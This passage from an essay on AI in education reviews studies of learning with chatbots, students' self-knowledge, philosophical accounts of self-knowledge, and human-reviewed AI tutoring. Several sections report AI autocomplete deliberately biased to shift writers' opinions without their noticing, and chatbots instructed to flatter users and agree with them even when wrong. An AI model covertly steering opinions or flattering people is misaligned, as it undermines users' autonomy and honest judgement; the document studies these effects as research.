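AI help doesn't always lower unaided performance. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In a random half of the sessions, students were allowed to use AI and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Everyone then took a short test without help. Students allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays unaided.

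They had spent about the same total time on the task, but less of it writing and more reading and searching for information. Contractor and Reyes separated students who used AI to explain things from students who had it do the work. The second group's essays improved while they had AI, but the advantage disappeared when they wrote without it. These students had also chosen how to use the AI, but the pattern matches the one for fractions.

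A longer delay may give a different result. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch* describes a randomized trial in which students took a surprise test 45 days after learning the material. Those who had studied with ChatGPT got 57.5% right, and those who had used traditional methods got 68.5%. The two trials also differ in other ways, so the delay may not explain why their results disagree.

### Do learners know what they have learned?

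Exam scores can show that students learned less, but not whether the students noticed. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured both how well people understood a concept and how well they thought they understood it. The study randomly assigned 85 participants, most of them university students, to one of four chatbots, all running Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model. One was a standard chatbot that gave full answers. Another asked participants to explain the answer back in their own words, a third presented counterarguments, and the fourth gave hints before solutions. Participants spent a few minutes learning about an academic concept with their chatbot, rated their understanding, and answered a question that a researcher graded.

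Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Students who had to explain answers back rated their understanding at 4.32 and scored 2.36. When both scales are converted to run from 0% to 100%, the first group rated its understanding at 91% and scored 63%, while the second rated its understanding at 83% and scored 79%. The gap was 28 points for the first group and 4 for the second.

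The exact gaps depend on treating a rating of 5 as a prediction of full marks, which the students may not have meant. But whatever the scale, the group that felt more knowledgeable scored lower. That difference in scores could be due to chance, since it wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073). On a harder task, a coin-weighing puzzle, students who got hints scored significantly higher than users of the standard chatbot, without reporting a heavier workload.

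All four groups used AI, so the experiment can't show that chatbots make students more overconfident than books do. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers than the other versions and lacked the quizzes and summaries they offered. Quizzes give students evidence about what they know, so the quizzes alone might improve calibration.

Contractor and Reyes found much better self-knowledge when they asked students how much AI had changed their test scores, or would have changed them if they had been allowed to use it. Students who had been allowed AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while the others overestimated it. An average can hide individual errors, as it does for Student B, but the groups that gained most also reported the largest gains, which would be unlikely if everyone were guessing.

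Students also understand the risk in general. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 essays on AI and learning by students at three Swiss schools. In 39 of them, students linked relying on AI to thinking less. One wrote, "I just didn't feel the need to actually engage my brain". The students wrote these first drafts before using AI, so the views are probably their own, but 49 students from similar schools can't represent students everywhere.

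On-demand AI help can slow the growth of learners' skills even when they know that it harms their learning. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes research on learners who got tips from an AI tutor at key moments, some of whom could also ask for help whenever they wanted. Learners who recognize the harm have accurate self-knowledge but still find it hard to act on.

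### Autocomplete that shifts opinions

Opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the best evidence comes from comparing people who saw different suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports two such experiments, conducted online by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants in total. The researchers published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

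In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. Some wrote alone. Others got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had told to favour testing, and could accept each one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion on standardized testing on a five-point scale. The researchers mixed in questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

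People who wrote with the biased suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. A school that measured a writing assistant's influence by counting accepted suggestions would miss its effect on these people.

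In the second experiment, which used GPT-4, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who saw biased suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, but the control group didn't.

Few participants seem to have noticed that the suggestions influenced them. About three-quarters of those who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Dolan reports that most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

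The averages don't prove that most people were wrong about whether they had been influenced. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved by one point and the other half didn't move, in which case the second half could truthfully say that they hadn't been influenced. To find out, researchers would need to compare each person's answer about influence with that person's change of opinion. The averages do show that asking people whether they were influenced would have been a poor way to discover that the suggestions changed opinions.

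Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. Suppose someone with doubts about standardized tests finishes an essay that mostly defends them. They might adjust their opinion to match what they wrote. They might infer their opinion from the essay, as a stranger would. Or the arguments for testing might come to mind more easily because they have been writing about them. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

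The participants weren't writing for a class, and the researchers measured only short-term effects. The opinions of a student who writes with the same assistant every week might change more than the participants' did, or the student might learn to ignore the suggestions. The suggestions also came from older models that the researchers had deliberately biased. An ordinary assistant might have a weaker bias, or different biases on different topics that partly cancel out.

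### How suggestions steer writers who feel in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens while people write. Three of the team, Advait Bhat, Mor Naaman and Maurice Jakesch, had also worked on the autocomplete experiments. The researchers asked 19 people to write about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a GPT-3-based model that took one side. Immediately afterwards, they replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

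Suggestions appeared when writers paused for about two seconds, often because they were working out what to say next. One writer said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Writers then tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the topic. If they accepted it, they often reworded it or added an example from their own lives, which made the AI's idea feel like their own.

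One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they hadn't been influenced, because they had rejected some suggestions. These writers could reject or edit any sentence, but they couldn't control which ideas the AI showed them. Even rejected suggestions could set the topic, since two writers who disagreed with a suggestion felt a need to argue against it.

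Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. People with AI took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7.5% sooner, probably because they spent much of the time they saved reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that a writer would mention it. For example, if 20% of writers would otherwise have mentioned addiction, about 50% would do so after seeing a suggestion about it. Counting only text that people wrote themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

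These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The suggestions were based on what people had already written, so someone who began writing about addiction would get more suggestions about it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because the side the AI took didn't depend on what anyone wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, and people with the positive assistant wrote more about staying connected. So the suggestions did steer what people wrote about, though the study wasn't designed to test whether this steering changed their opinions.

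### Do warnings reduce the influence?

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling participants about the AI's bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether they were warned before they wrote or told immediately afterwards. This surprised the researchers, since similar measures have had some success against misinformation.

A larger experiment tested warnings about sycophantic AI, which flatters people and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A chatbot could easily do the same with a student who asks whether a teacher's mark was unfair.

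Some participants saw no label during the conversation. Others saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with a statement that this can harm relationships and well-being. The table shows how each label changed people's answers compared with no label, measured in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference:

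| Label | Trust in the AI's morals | AI seemed objective | "I was in the right" | Willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI" | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Warning about agreement | −0.18* | −0.11* | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| Warning about agreement and harm | −0.16* | −0.11* | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two warnings slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but they didn't reliably make people less convinced that they were right or more willing to reconcile. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection". A company could show that its label made users more sceptical even if they remained just as open to flattery.

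However, the contrast is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The warnings' estimated effect on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) is close to their effect on how objective the AI seemed (−0.11), though only the effect on perceived objectivity was statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the warnings could have reduced people's certainty by anything from zero to about 0.2 standard deviations. They may have helped a little, but the evidence is too weak for a school to count on them.

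One possible reason is that people believe a warning but think it applies to others. This could also explain why students who see the dangers of AI for learning in general keep asking it for answers. Another is that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't change. Participants felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them.

#### Would a fuller explanation work better?

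These warnings contained much less information than a full explanation could. For the essay on standardized testing, an explanation could state that the developer had told the AI to favour tests, mark each suggestion that favoured them, and list the main opposing arguments. None of these experiments tested an explanation that detailed, so they don't show that explanations would fail.

Some parts of such an explanation would probably be more useful than others. Telling people which way the AI leans might let them correct for it, but they would have to guess by how much. Marking the biased suggestions would help people reject them, although opinions also shifted among people who accepted none. Listing the missing arguments seems more promising because it would give people something new to consider. But even a good list from the AI would interrupt writers who were still working out their own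 ideas. Williams-Ceci and colleagues wonder whether warnings would work better alongside the biased suggestions than before or after the task.

All of these measures require someone to know about the bias. The researchers knew because they had created it, but the developer of a classroom assistant may not know that it favours certain arguments, in which case nobody can warn the students. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, a precaution that works whether or not anyone has found the bias.

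## Why might no explanation of the system give people self-knowledge?

A teacher or student could fully understand why a writing assistant made each suggestion, including any biases its developer had missed, and still not know what they themselves think. This follows from agentialism, the philosophical view that people know their own opinions by forming them. If agentialists are right, better explanations of the system can't supply this kind of self-knowledge, because people have to form their opinions themselves. The view has serious critics, though, and even its supporters don't apply it to every kind of self-knowledge.

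### Knowing your opinion by making up your mind

If someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you will probably think about armies and alliances, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be a war, rather than search your mind for the belief. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave this example in 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) describes several rival theories that start from it. Philosophers call the idea transparency of belief, because people answer a question about their belief by looking through it to the world.

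Self-knowledge is unrelated to system transparency. A school could publish everything about its marking software even if no teacher had formed an opinion of any essay.

Evans's observation raises the question of why a teacher can learn whether they think an argument is thin by rereading the essay rather than examining their own mind. Richard Moran, a leading agentialist, answers that people have a right to assume that their beliefs follow their reasons, because rational thought would be impossible without that assumption. If the essay convinces the teacher that the argument is thin, the teacher can say "I think it's thin" without looking for further signs of the belief. According to *Moran on self-knowledge and practical agency*, Moran wants to explain why such knowledge is immediate, doesn't rest on evidence, and has a special authority.

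On this view, evidence about yourself is no substitute for making up your mind. Software that has studied a teacher's past marks might predict, with 90% confidence, that the teacher will find an essay's argument thin. The prediction may well be right, but a teacher who accepted it instead of reading the essay would know their own opinion only in the way they might know a colleague's. Moran thinks that people who have to work out their beliefs from evidence about themselves are alienated from those beliefs. In this example, the teacher doesn't even have the opinion yet, because they haven't read the essay.

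Agentialists still have to explain why any of this counts as knowledge. You know where your dog is only if your belief depends on where the dog is. Agentialists start from people's control over their beliefs, and controlling something isn't obviously a way of knowing it. Tyler Burge answers that people have a duty to keep their beliefs consistent and in line with the evidence, and that they can't do this without relying on judgements about what they believe. This explains why people need such judgements, but it is less clear that it shows the judgements are correct.

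### The argument in four steps

Applied to AI suggestions, the agentialist argument looks like this:

1. A system explanation gives the reasons why an AI system produced its output.
2. People know what they believe about a question, and why they believe it, by making up their minds in light of considerations that bear on the question.
3. A person can understand why the system produced its output without weighing those considerations, which leaves their own reasons unformed.
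4. Therefore, a system explanation can't by itself give people knowledge of what they believe or why.

In the earlier essay-scorer example, evidence earned a student 17 points and length earned 13. A teacher who learns this knows more about the scorer but has not yet considered whether the essay is any good. Sometimes a system's reason for a score is also a good reason for judging the essay that way. If the system took off marks because no source has a date, a teacher can adopt that reason, but still has to check the sources and decide whether missing dates matter.

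The conclusion is only that an explanation of the system cannot give people self-knowledge by itself. If the argument is right, an explanation could still prompt someone to think, or give them something to think about, but understanding the explanation could not replace the thinking.

Casey Doyle's *Listening to algorithms* (2024) is the paper closest to this argument, but it runs in the opposite direction. Doyle starts from the thought that there is something out of place about handing an inquiry into your own mind to an AI system, and compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, people feel entitled to be an exception to a verdict that rests on a certain kind of evidence. A defendant might object, for example, to a risk score based on how other people with similar records behaved. Doyle then argues that agentialism can justify this feeling, and treats that as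 a reason to accept agentialism.

So Doyle uses the unease to argue for agentialism, which premise 2 of the four-step argument relies on. Someone who feels no unease about asking software what they think has one less reason to accept that premise. In 2025, Ning Fan replied to a related paper by Doyle with *Why AI is not an Epistemic Authority Regarding Our Own Minds*, and Doyle has a further answer forthcoming.

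### A teacher who adopts a drafted comment

Suppose the system drafts the comment "Your argument is thin because you never answer the main objection", and a teacher approves it. Whether the teacher knows their own opinion depends on how they came to approve the comment.

One teacher reads the essay, looks for an answer to the objection, finds none and agrees. This teacher knows what they think and why, even though the AI system suggested the reason. Agentialists don't require people to come up with all their own reasons, which few people could do for many of their opinions.

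Another teacher, with 29 more essays to mark, approves the comment without reading the essay because the system is usually right. This teacher does have a reason to think the argument is thin, since the system's good track record is evidence, just as a trusted colleague's word would be. If asked, the teacher could truthfully say, "It's probably thin, because the software is usually right about these things." That is a form of self-knowledge, and published accuracy figures may have contributed to it. But the teacher has no opinion based on the essay, and the student will assume the comment expresses one.

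A third teacher skims the essay, approves the comment, and later tells the student, "I thought your argument was thin because you didn't answer the objection." The teacher is sincere, but if they would have approved almost any comment the system wrote, they are wrong about their own reasons. A well-written rationale could make this mistake easier to make by giving the teacher a respectable reason to repeat.

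People do make mistakes about why they chose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose between products and explained their choice by the products' quality. The products were all alike, and the choices apparently depended on their placement. Wilson later accepted that people do have privileged access to the conscious causes of their responses. The teacher who deliberately deferred to the software therefore probably knows that they deferred, while the teacher who skimmed may not.

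Even the careful teacher who thinks about the essay learns only what they believe now, not what they believed before they saw the draft. In 2005, Nishi Shah and David Velleman objected to transparency accounts on the grounds that considering a question may create a new belief instead of revealing an old one. People whose opinions shifted in the autocomplete experiments may likewise have known exactly what they thought but not how they had come to think it.

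Evidence can help explain how someone came to hold an opinion, because that is a question about causes. From a record of what the software displayed and when, the teacher could learn that the word "thin" was on the screen before they opened the essay. Information about the system could add to self-knowledge in this way, although it would show only that the draft could have influenced the teacher.

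### What deciding can't settle

A student can't find out whether they can add fractions by making up their mind that they can. They have to try some sums without help and see how many they get right. An AI system that records the results may well give the student a more accurate picture than private reflection would. Agentialists can accept this, because they apply their account only to beliefs, intentions and other attitudes that people can hold for reasons. Premise 2 therefore covers some classroom questions and not others:

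| Question | What settles it | What an AI system can add |
|---|---|---|
| Can I add fractions? | Sums the student does without help | A record of right and wrong answers |
| Do I think this argument is thin? | Making up one's mind about the essay | Points to consider |
| Did the draft change my opinion? | What the person would have thought without it | A record of what appeared on the screen |
| Do I avoid hard problems? | Past choices, the reasons for them, and what the student does next | A count of past choices |

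Inferentialists go further and hold that even knowledge of our own attitudes often rests on evidence. In an example from Krista Lawlor, a woman named Katherine notices the words "have another" going through her mind as she stands by her son's crib. She isn't sure whether this is a real wish for another child or an idle thought. She imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she does want one. Peter Carruthers holds that people understand their own minds with the same mental system they use to understand other people's.

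If self-knowledge works like this, an AI system could supply some of the evidence. A teacher might learn from their marking records that they have given low marks all year to essays without a counterargument. They could reasonably conclude that they care more about counterarguments than they had realized.

But inferentialism doesn't automatically defeat the four-step argument. Alex Byrne is an inferentialist who accepts Evans's observation. He holds that people reason from "the argument is thin" to "I believe that the argument is thin". Although this looks like a bad inference, since many arguments are thin without anyone believing it, it can't mislead people about their own beliefs, because nobody reasons from a premise they don't already believe. So on Byrne's account, the teacher still has to form a view of the essay first, which is close to what premise 2 requires.

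Lawlor's approach is a bigger threat to premise 2, because it lets people discover an attitude from their feelings and behaviour. But the evidence has to be about the person, and when a system suggests a comment on an essay, an explanation of the system is about the system. An inferentialist could therefore accept the argument's conclusion without accepting agentialism. This reasoning does not apply when the system's output is a claim about the person who reads it.

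### "You avoid hard problems"

Suppose a maths program displays the message "You avoid hard problems" to a student. The accompanying explanation is that the student skipped 14 of the last 20 problems the program rates as hard, but only 3 of the last 20 it rates as easy. This is a system explanation, since it shows what produced the output, but it is also evidence about the student. Inferentialists would say it can improve the student's self-knowledge, and they seem to be right, since the student may never have noticed the pattern or may have preferred not to notice it.

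The numbers don't show why the student skipped the problems. Perhaps the hard ones came at the end of the lesson, or the class had already done them on the board. The student may know the reason even though the program has no record of it. A student who knows what the program counted as "avoiding" can object, especially if the software lets students correct its records.

Without that chance, a student who trusts the program could adopt a false belief about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes her therapist's claim that she doesn't. Kate might not have learned how she felt from an explanation of the therapist's reasoning, but it could have helped her reject the mistaken claim.

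The usual arguments for first-person authority don't give students the last word on what they are like. In Doyle's *There's Something About Authority*, the presumption of truth applies when people say what conscious mental state they are currently in, and anyone who wants to overturn it must be able to explain how the speaker went wrong. This would protect a student who says "I'm not bored" to software that has detected boredom, but not one who says "I never avoid hard problems", since that is a claim about a pattern of behaviour.

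Agentialists have a stronger point about what the student does next. Before another hard problem, the student can ask "Will I skip it?" or "Shall I try it?" The record suggests a 70% chance of skipping, but a student who settles the matter that way is predicting what they will do rather than deciding. Victoria McGeer argues that describing our own attitudes commits us to acting in ways that fit them, and that we predict our own behaviour well partly because we can make the predictions come true. If this extends to habits, a student who accepts "I avoid hard problems" as a fixed fact may help to make it true. But if the student resolves to tackle hard problems and then skips the next ten, the program's description was more accurate than theirs.

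#### Can an algorithm know a student better than the student does?

Razinsky (2023) argues in *Better than they know themselves* that what algorithms know about a person is a different kind of knowledge from self-understanding, which is a continuing effort to make sense of one's own experience and partly makes people who they are. Razinsky therefore objects to the popular claim that algorithms will soon know people better than people know themselves, but accepts that algorithms can know a vast amount about a person, some of it before the person does.

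The main example comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realized at 21 that he was gay. Harari asks what would have happened if software had worked this out when he was 14, from how his eyes moved on a beach. Razinsky replies that the software might have classified him correctly, but that coming to understand himself as gay was part of what made him gay in the sense that mattered to him. Similarly, the program's count can prompt a student to work out why they skip hard problems and whether they mind, but it can't do this for them. Working it out may change what the habit means, and perhaps the habit itself.

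Razinsky also argues that people are bad at knowing themselves and that their blind spots are an essential part of who they are. Friends may know all about a person's outbursts of rage while the person hardly admits to being angry. For Razinsky, the denial belongs to that person as much as the rage does, so a complete and unbiased record would miss something. This is a less convincing objection to knowledge from outside, because the friends could notice the denial too. Software could do something similar by comparing what a student says about hard problems with how often the student skips them.

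Razinsky cites Moran with approval, but their views fit together awkwardly. Moran's argument assumes that people's beliefs follow their reasons, whereas Razinsky thinks the rational, independent judge of Enlightenment philosophy was always a myth, and concedes that algorithms know better than that figure. Razinsky also cites Ursula Renz's classification, in which people are more likely to learn about their character traits and capacities from others. That suggests a program might be quite a good source on whether someone avoids hard problems, but a poor one on what they believe.

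### Personalized models and human teachers

Some philosophers are more hopeful about AI as a source of self-knowledge. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose using language models as moral advisers, each trained on a person's writing or other information about them. Such a model could identify the person's values as they change over time and state them explicitly. It could also help the person think about who they want to become and what they would need to do. The proposal is partly speculative, and Giubilini and colleagues say it is uncertain whether language models can provide such insights.

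The two parts of the proposal fit different theories. Inferring someone's values from their writing is inferentialism with more data. Helping them decide who to become is closer to agentialism, since the person has to make the decision. A student might learn from a model that they praise risk-taking in every essay but always choose the safest topic. They could then conclude that they don't really value risk, or choose a bolder topic next time. The observation would be useful in either case, but the student would still have to choose between them.

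*Knowing Ourselves with AI*, a paper presented at the American Educational Research Association's meeting in April 2026, also draws on both theories. It proposes a "modified tool-assisted approach" to clarify when AI can support people's control over their own beliefs and when it undermines that control. The aim is to protect learners' autonomy in self-knowledge, and the danger it identifies is treating AI-generated insights as authoritative. The abstract doesn't list the conditions for safe use, but inferentialists and agentialists could both accept the condition that students treat an AI's claim about them as evidence to examine and remain free to reject it.

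Holding AI to a standard that people don't meet would be unfair. Teachers tell students that they are careless, or gifted, or not really maths people, and some students believe it for life. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, points out that people form their stories about themselves in conversation with others. A sister might agree that Osler is bossy but doubt that Osler is quiet. Such conversations can correct a flattering story, but a family that keeps bringing up childhood mistakes can make it hard for someone to see themselves as an adult.

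Osler separates three things that AI can affect. Self-knowledge is factual information about oneself, self-understanding is how one interprets it, and self-narratives are the stories one builds about who one is. Osler argues that AI tools aren't neutral, because they select what people learn about themselves and influence how they interpret it. Osler doesn't deny that technology can improve all three. Symptom-tracking apps, for example, have helped women and their doctors diagnose endometriosis.

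One danger is that numbers can give people a satisfying feeling of understanding that makes them stop asking questions, which C. Thi Nguyen calls the seduction of clarity. A student who reads that they skipped 70% of hard problems may never ask who decided which problems were hard. Osler also warns of narrative deference, in which people give someone else authority over the story of an experience central to their own lives. Chatbots may encourage this because they feel like someone to talk to and people often trust them as impartial machines.

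Chatbots can have the opposite effect because they tend to agree with their users. A student who wants to hear that they are fearless can probably find one that will say so. Human teachers have some of the same faults, and a teacher with a grudge could do more damage than a maths program. But a student can usually ask a teacher what they meant, and can compare one teacher's opinion with another's. Osler doesn't measure how often students defer to chatbots, so it is unclear whether AI makes these problems worse overall or mainly changes their form.

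### When the choice is to accept or reject

A teacher can know their own mind and still have little influence over what happens. Bodong Chen (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, treats AI as part of education's epistemic infrastructure, meaning the systems through which people create, check and share knowledge. The paper adapts three conditions from Lavinia Marin's 2022 work on social media for judging whether such a system supports people's control over what they come to know:

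- *Skilled epistemic actions*: people can use their expertise, for instance by questioning a suggestion or changing the criteria behind it.
- *Epistemic sensitivity*: people can recognize when they ought to use that expertise.
- *Habit-building*: repeated use makes careful judgement more automatic, instead of making acceptance automatic.

A system that lets a teacher only accept or reject a suggested mark does not meet the first condition, because the teacher has the final say but little opportunity to use what they know about teaching.

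Chen applied the conditions to Brisk Teaching, a browser extension that drafts comments on students' essays. Teachers can edit the comments, so the tool allows skilled work. But the software decides which parts of an essay deserve a comment and where each comment goes, and teachers can't easily see why. A teacher who edits every drafted comment may still not notice a paragraph that needed a comment and didn't get one. Chen also reports the founder's claim that a teacher can grade 147 essays in one afternoon without sacrificing quality. In a four-hour afternoon, that is about 98 seconds per essay, which leaves hardly any time to disagree with a comment or notice a missing one.

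Explanations could help with the second condition. Chen lists contextual explanations among the features that might prompt people to examine an AI output critically. Explanations do less for the other two conditions. They don't let a teacher change the marking criteria, and a teacher in the habit of approving drafts may stop reading the explanations too. Chen fears that teachers will become less skilled at assessment and know less about their students, because writing comments is one of the ways they get to know them. These predictions are based on the product's design and marketing, since Chen didn't observe teachers using it.

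Other philosophers doubt that relying on something you can't understand threatens agency. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira argues that it need not, because social decision-making already involves such reliance. Teachers, for example, apply an exam board's grade boundaries without knowing how its committee argued about them. Chen similarly accepts that people can leave weather forecasting to others and still decide for themselves what to do about snow.

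For Chen, the important difference is a system's purpose. Weather services try to be accurate, while social media platforms try to hold people's attention. If Chen is right, teachers should want to know what a marking assistant was designed to achieve, perhaps more than how it calculates a mark.

### Explaining a practice doesn't justify it

*Freedom at Work* (Vredenburgh, 2022) makes one of the strongest cases for explanation and also shows the limits of its value. The paper begins with an imaginary society that an algorithm has made perfectly just, although nobody can understand how. Many people feel that something is still missing. According to Vredenburgh, this is because the citizens can't take an informed stance towards the institutions that run their lives. Understanding an institution is part of having such a stance, whether for or against it, so explanations are valuable in themselves.

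This requires what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, one that shows what makes a practice good or bad. Most explanations that XAI produces are of a different sort. A normative explanation usually doesn't need technical details. If it is wrong to keep people in jail because they can't afford bail, they can object without knowing how an algorithm set the amount. Occasionally a system's rules do matter. When the US state of Indiana automated its welfare system, the software labelled any paperwork error "failure to cooperate", and the number of denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. Vredenburgh thinks knowing this rule helps reveal that the system's function was to police and punish poor people.

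An explanation can also show that a practice isn't worth supporting. Vredenburgh concludes that even complete transparency can't make it rational to identify with a job whose purpose is objectionable. A poster version, *Alienation and the AI-Driven Workplace*, makes the same point about institutions and asks how to be a good teacher in an oppressive society.

Two schools might use the same marking assistant, one to give teachers more time to talk with students and the other to double its class sizes. The explanations of each mark would be identical in both schools. A teacher could reasonably support the first policy and oppose the second, but only if someone explains the policies as well as the marks. Even then, the teacher might fully understand the second school's budget and still think the policy is wrong.

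Explaining how an institution shapes people's work can contribute to their self-knowledge. Vredenburgh argues that people who understand this can see that they share a position with others, which may help them act together. For example, a teacher who has blamed their rushed comments on their own disorganization might learn that every colleague has 200 drafts to approve by Friday. They would then know something true about themselves as a teacher, without any explanation of how the system wrote the drafts.

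### Which premises can experiments test?

Premise 1 only defines a system explanation, so there is nothing to test. Experiments mostly can't test Premise 2 either. Moran and Byrne could watch the same teacher reread an essay and agree on everything the teacher did, yet still disagree about why this gave the teacher self-knowledge. But experiments can provide evidence against the assumption behind Moran's version, that beliefs generally follow reasons. This assumption would be harder to defend if people's carefully considered opinions often failed to match their later behavior.

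Premise 3 is only that people *can* understand an explanation without forming their own reasons, so one example is enough to make it true. Schools need to know how often this happens, which researchers can measure. They could ask teachers to mark an essay that has both a thin argument and weak sources. Some teachers, chosen at random, would get a draft comment that mentions only the thin argument, and the others would get no draft. The next day, all of them would give the main reason for their mark without seeing the draft again.

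Suppose 30% of the teachers without a draft cite the thin argument, compared with 70% of those who saw the draft. Allowing for chance, the draft must have changed the reason given by at least 40% of the second group. If only 10% of that group say the draft made a difference, at least 30% were influenced without recognizing it. Unlike the averages in the autocomplete experiments, a yes-or-no outcome like this one gives a minimum number of people who were wrong about being influenced. Giving a random half of the teachers who see the draft an explanation of the system would test whether the explanation helps them recognize the draft's influence.

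Researchers can also test Chen's prediction about habits by following teachers who use the tool for a year and then comparing their unaided comments with those of teachers who never had it. They could find out whether teachers become more willing to support a school's marking policy when they learn the reasons for it, but a rise in support from 40% to 60% wouldn't show that the policy deserved support.

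## Does a teacher's approval keep AI suggestions under human judgement?

A common answer to worries about AI suggestions is to have a person approve each one before a student sees it. Three randomized trials tested versions of this in real courses, and on the main outcomes students did at least as well as with human help alone. But no trial included a group that got the AI's drafts without human review, so we can't tell from them how much the review contributed.

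### Tutor CoPilot: suggestions on request

*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for tutors who taught maths by text chat to students in grades 3 to 6 in a school district in the southern United States. Tutors could press a button to have GPT-4 suggest three replies based on the last ten messages, each using a different teaching strategy. They could send one, edit it, ask for another strategy, or ignore them all.

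The trial ran from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors, a random half of whom had the tool. Each lesson had a short test, the "exit ticket", which students had to pass without the tutor's help before moving on. They passed in 66% of sessions when the tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor didn't. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65%. It seemed to do little for the highest-rated tutors, although the difference in benefit between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. End-of-year maths scores didn't change, but most students had spent very little time with tutors who had the tool.

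Tutors with the tool asked students somewhat more often to explain their reasoning, and offered generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!" less often. This may be why their students did better.

Tutors used the tool in only about 29% of the sessions where they could. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, which is roughly the average gain of 4 points divided by 0.29. The estimate assumes that having the tool made no difference in the other 71% of sessions. That may be wrong, because these tutors had extra training and could have reused a good question from an earlier suggestion.

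Of the three systems, this one left the most to tutors, who decided whether to ask for help before they saw any draft. They also had to adapt the suggestions. Some told the researchers that the suggestions were "too smart" for the students' grade level and needed simpler language.

### LearnLM: a tutor behind every message

In the second trial, tutors had to deal with an AI draft at every turn of the conversation. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on the maths platform Eedi with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools.

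When students in one group got the first question of a unit wrong, they saw a pre-written hint. Students in the other group got a chat session, which the platform randomly assigned either to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM under a tutor's supervision. In the supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message and one of 17 experienced teachers approved, edited or replaced it. The table shows the estimated success rates:

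| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence of learning, because students answered a question on a new topic before any help with it. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The study included only students who started the next unit on the same day, so it can't show whether the advantage lasted.

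Tutors sent 2,691 of the 3,617 drafts (74.4%) exactly as LearnLM wrote them. Of the changes they made, 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, 19.5% concerned tone and 44.3% concerned pacing. LearnLM often kept asking students to explain an answer they had already got right. One tutor described a typical reaction: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Deciding when to let a student go takes judgement about that student, and a tutor who approved drafts without reading them couldn't have done it.

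The researchers report no harmful messages and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. However, the reviewers looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. In one of these, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected it to 3. If a tutor had approved that draft, the error wouldn't have appeared in the count.

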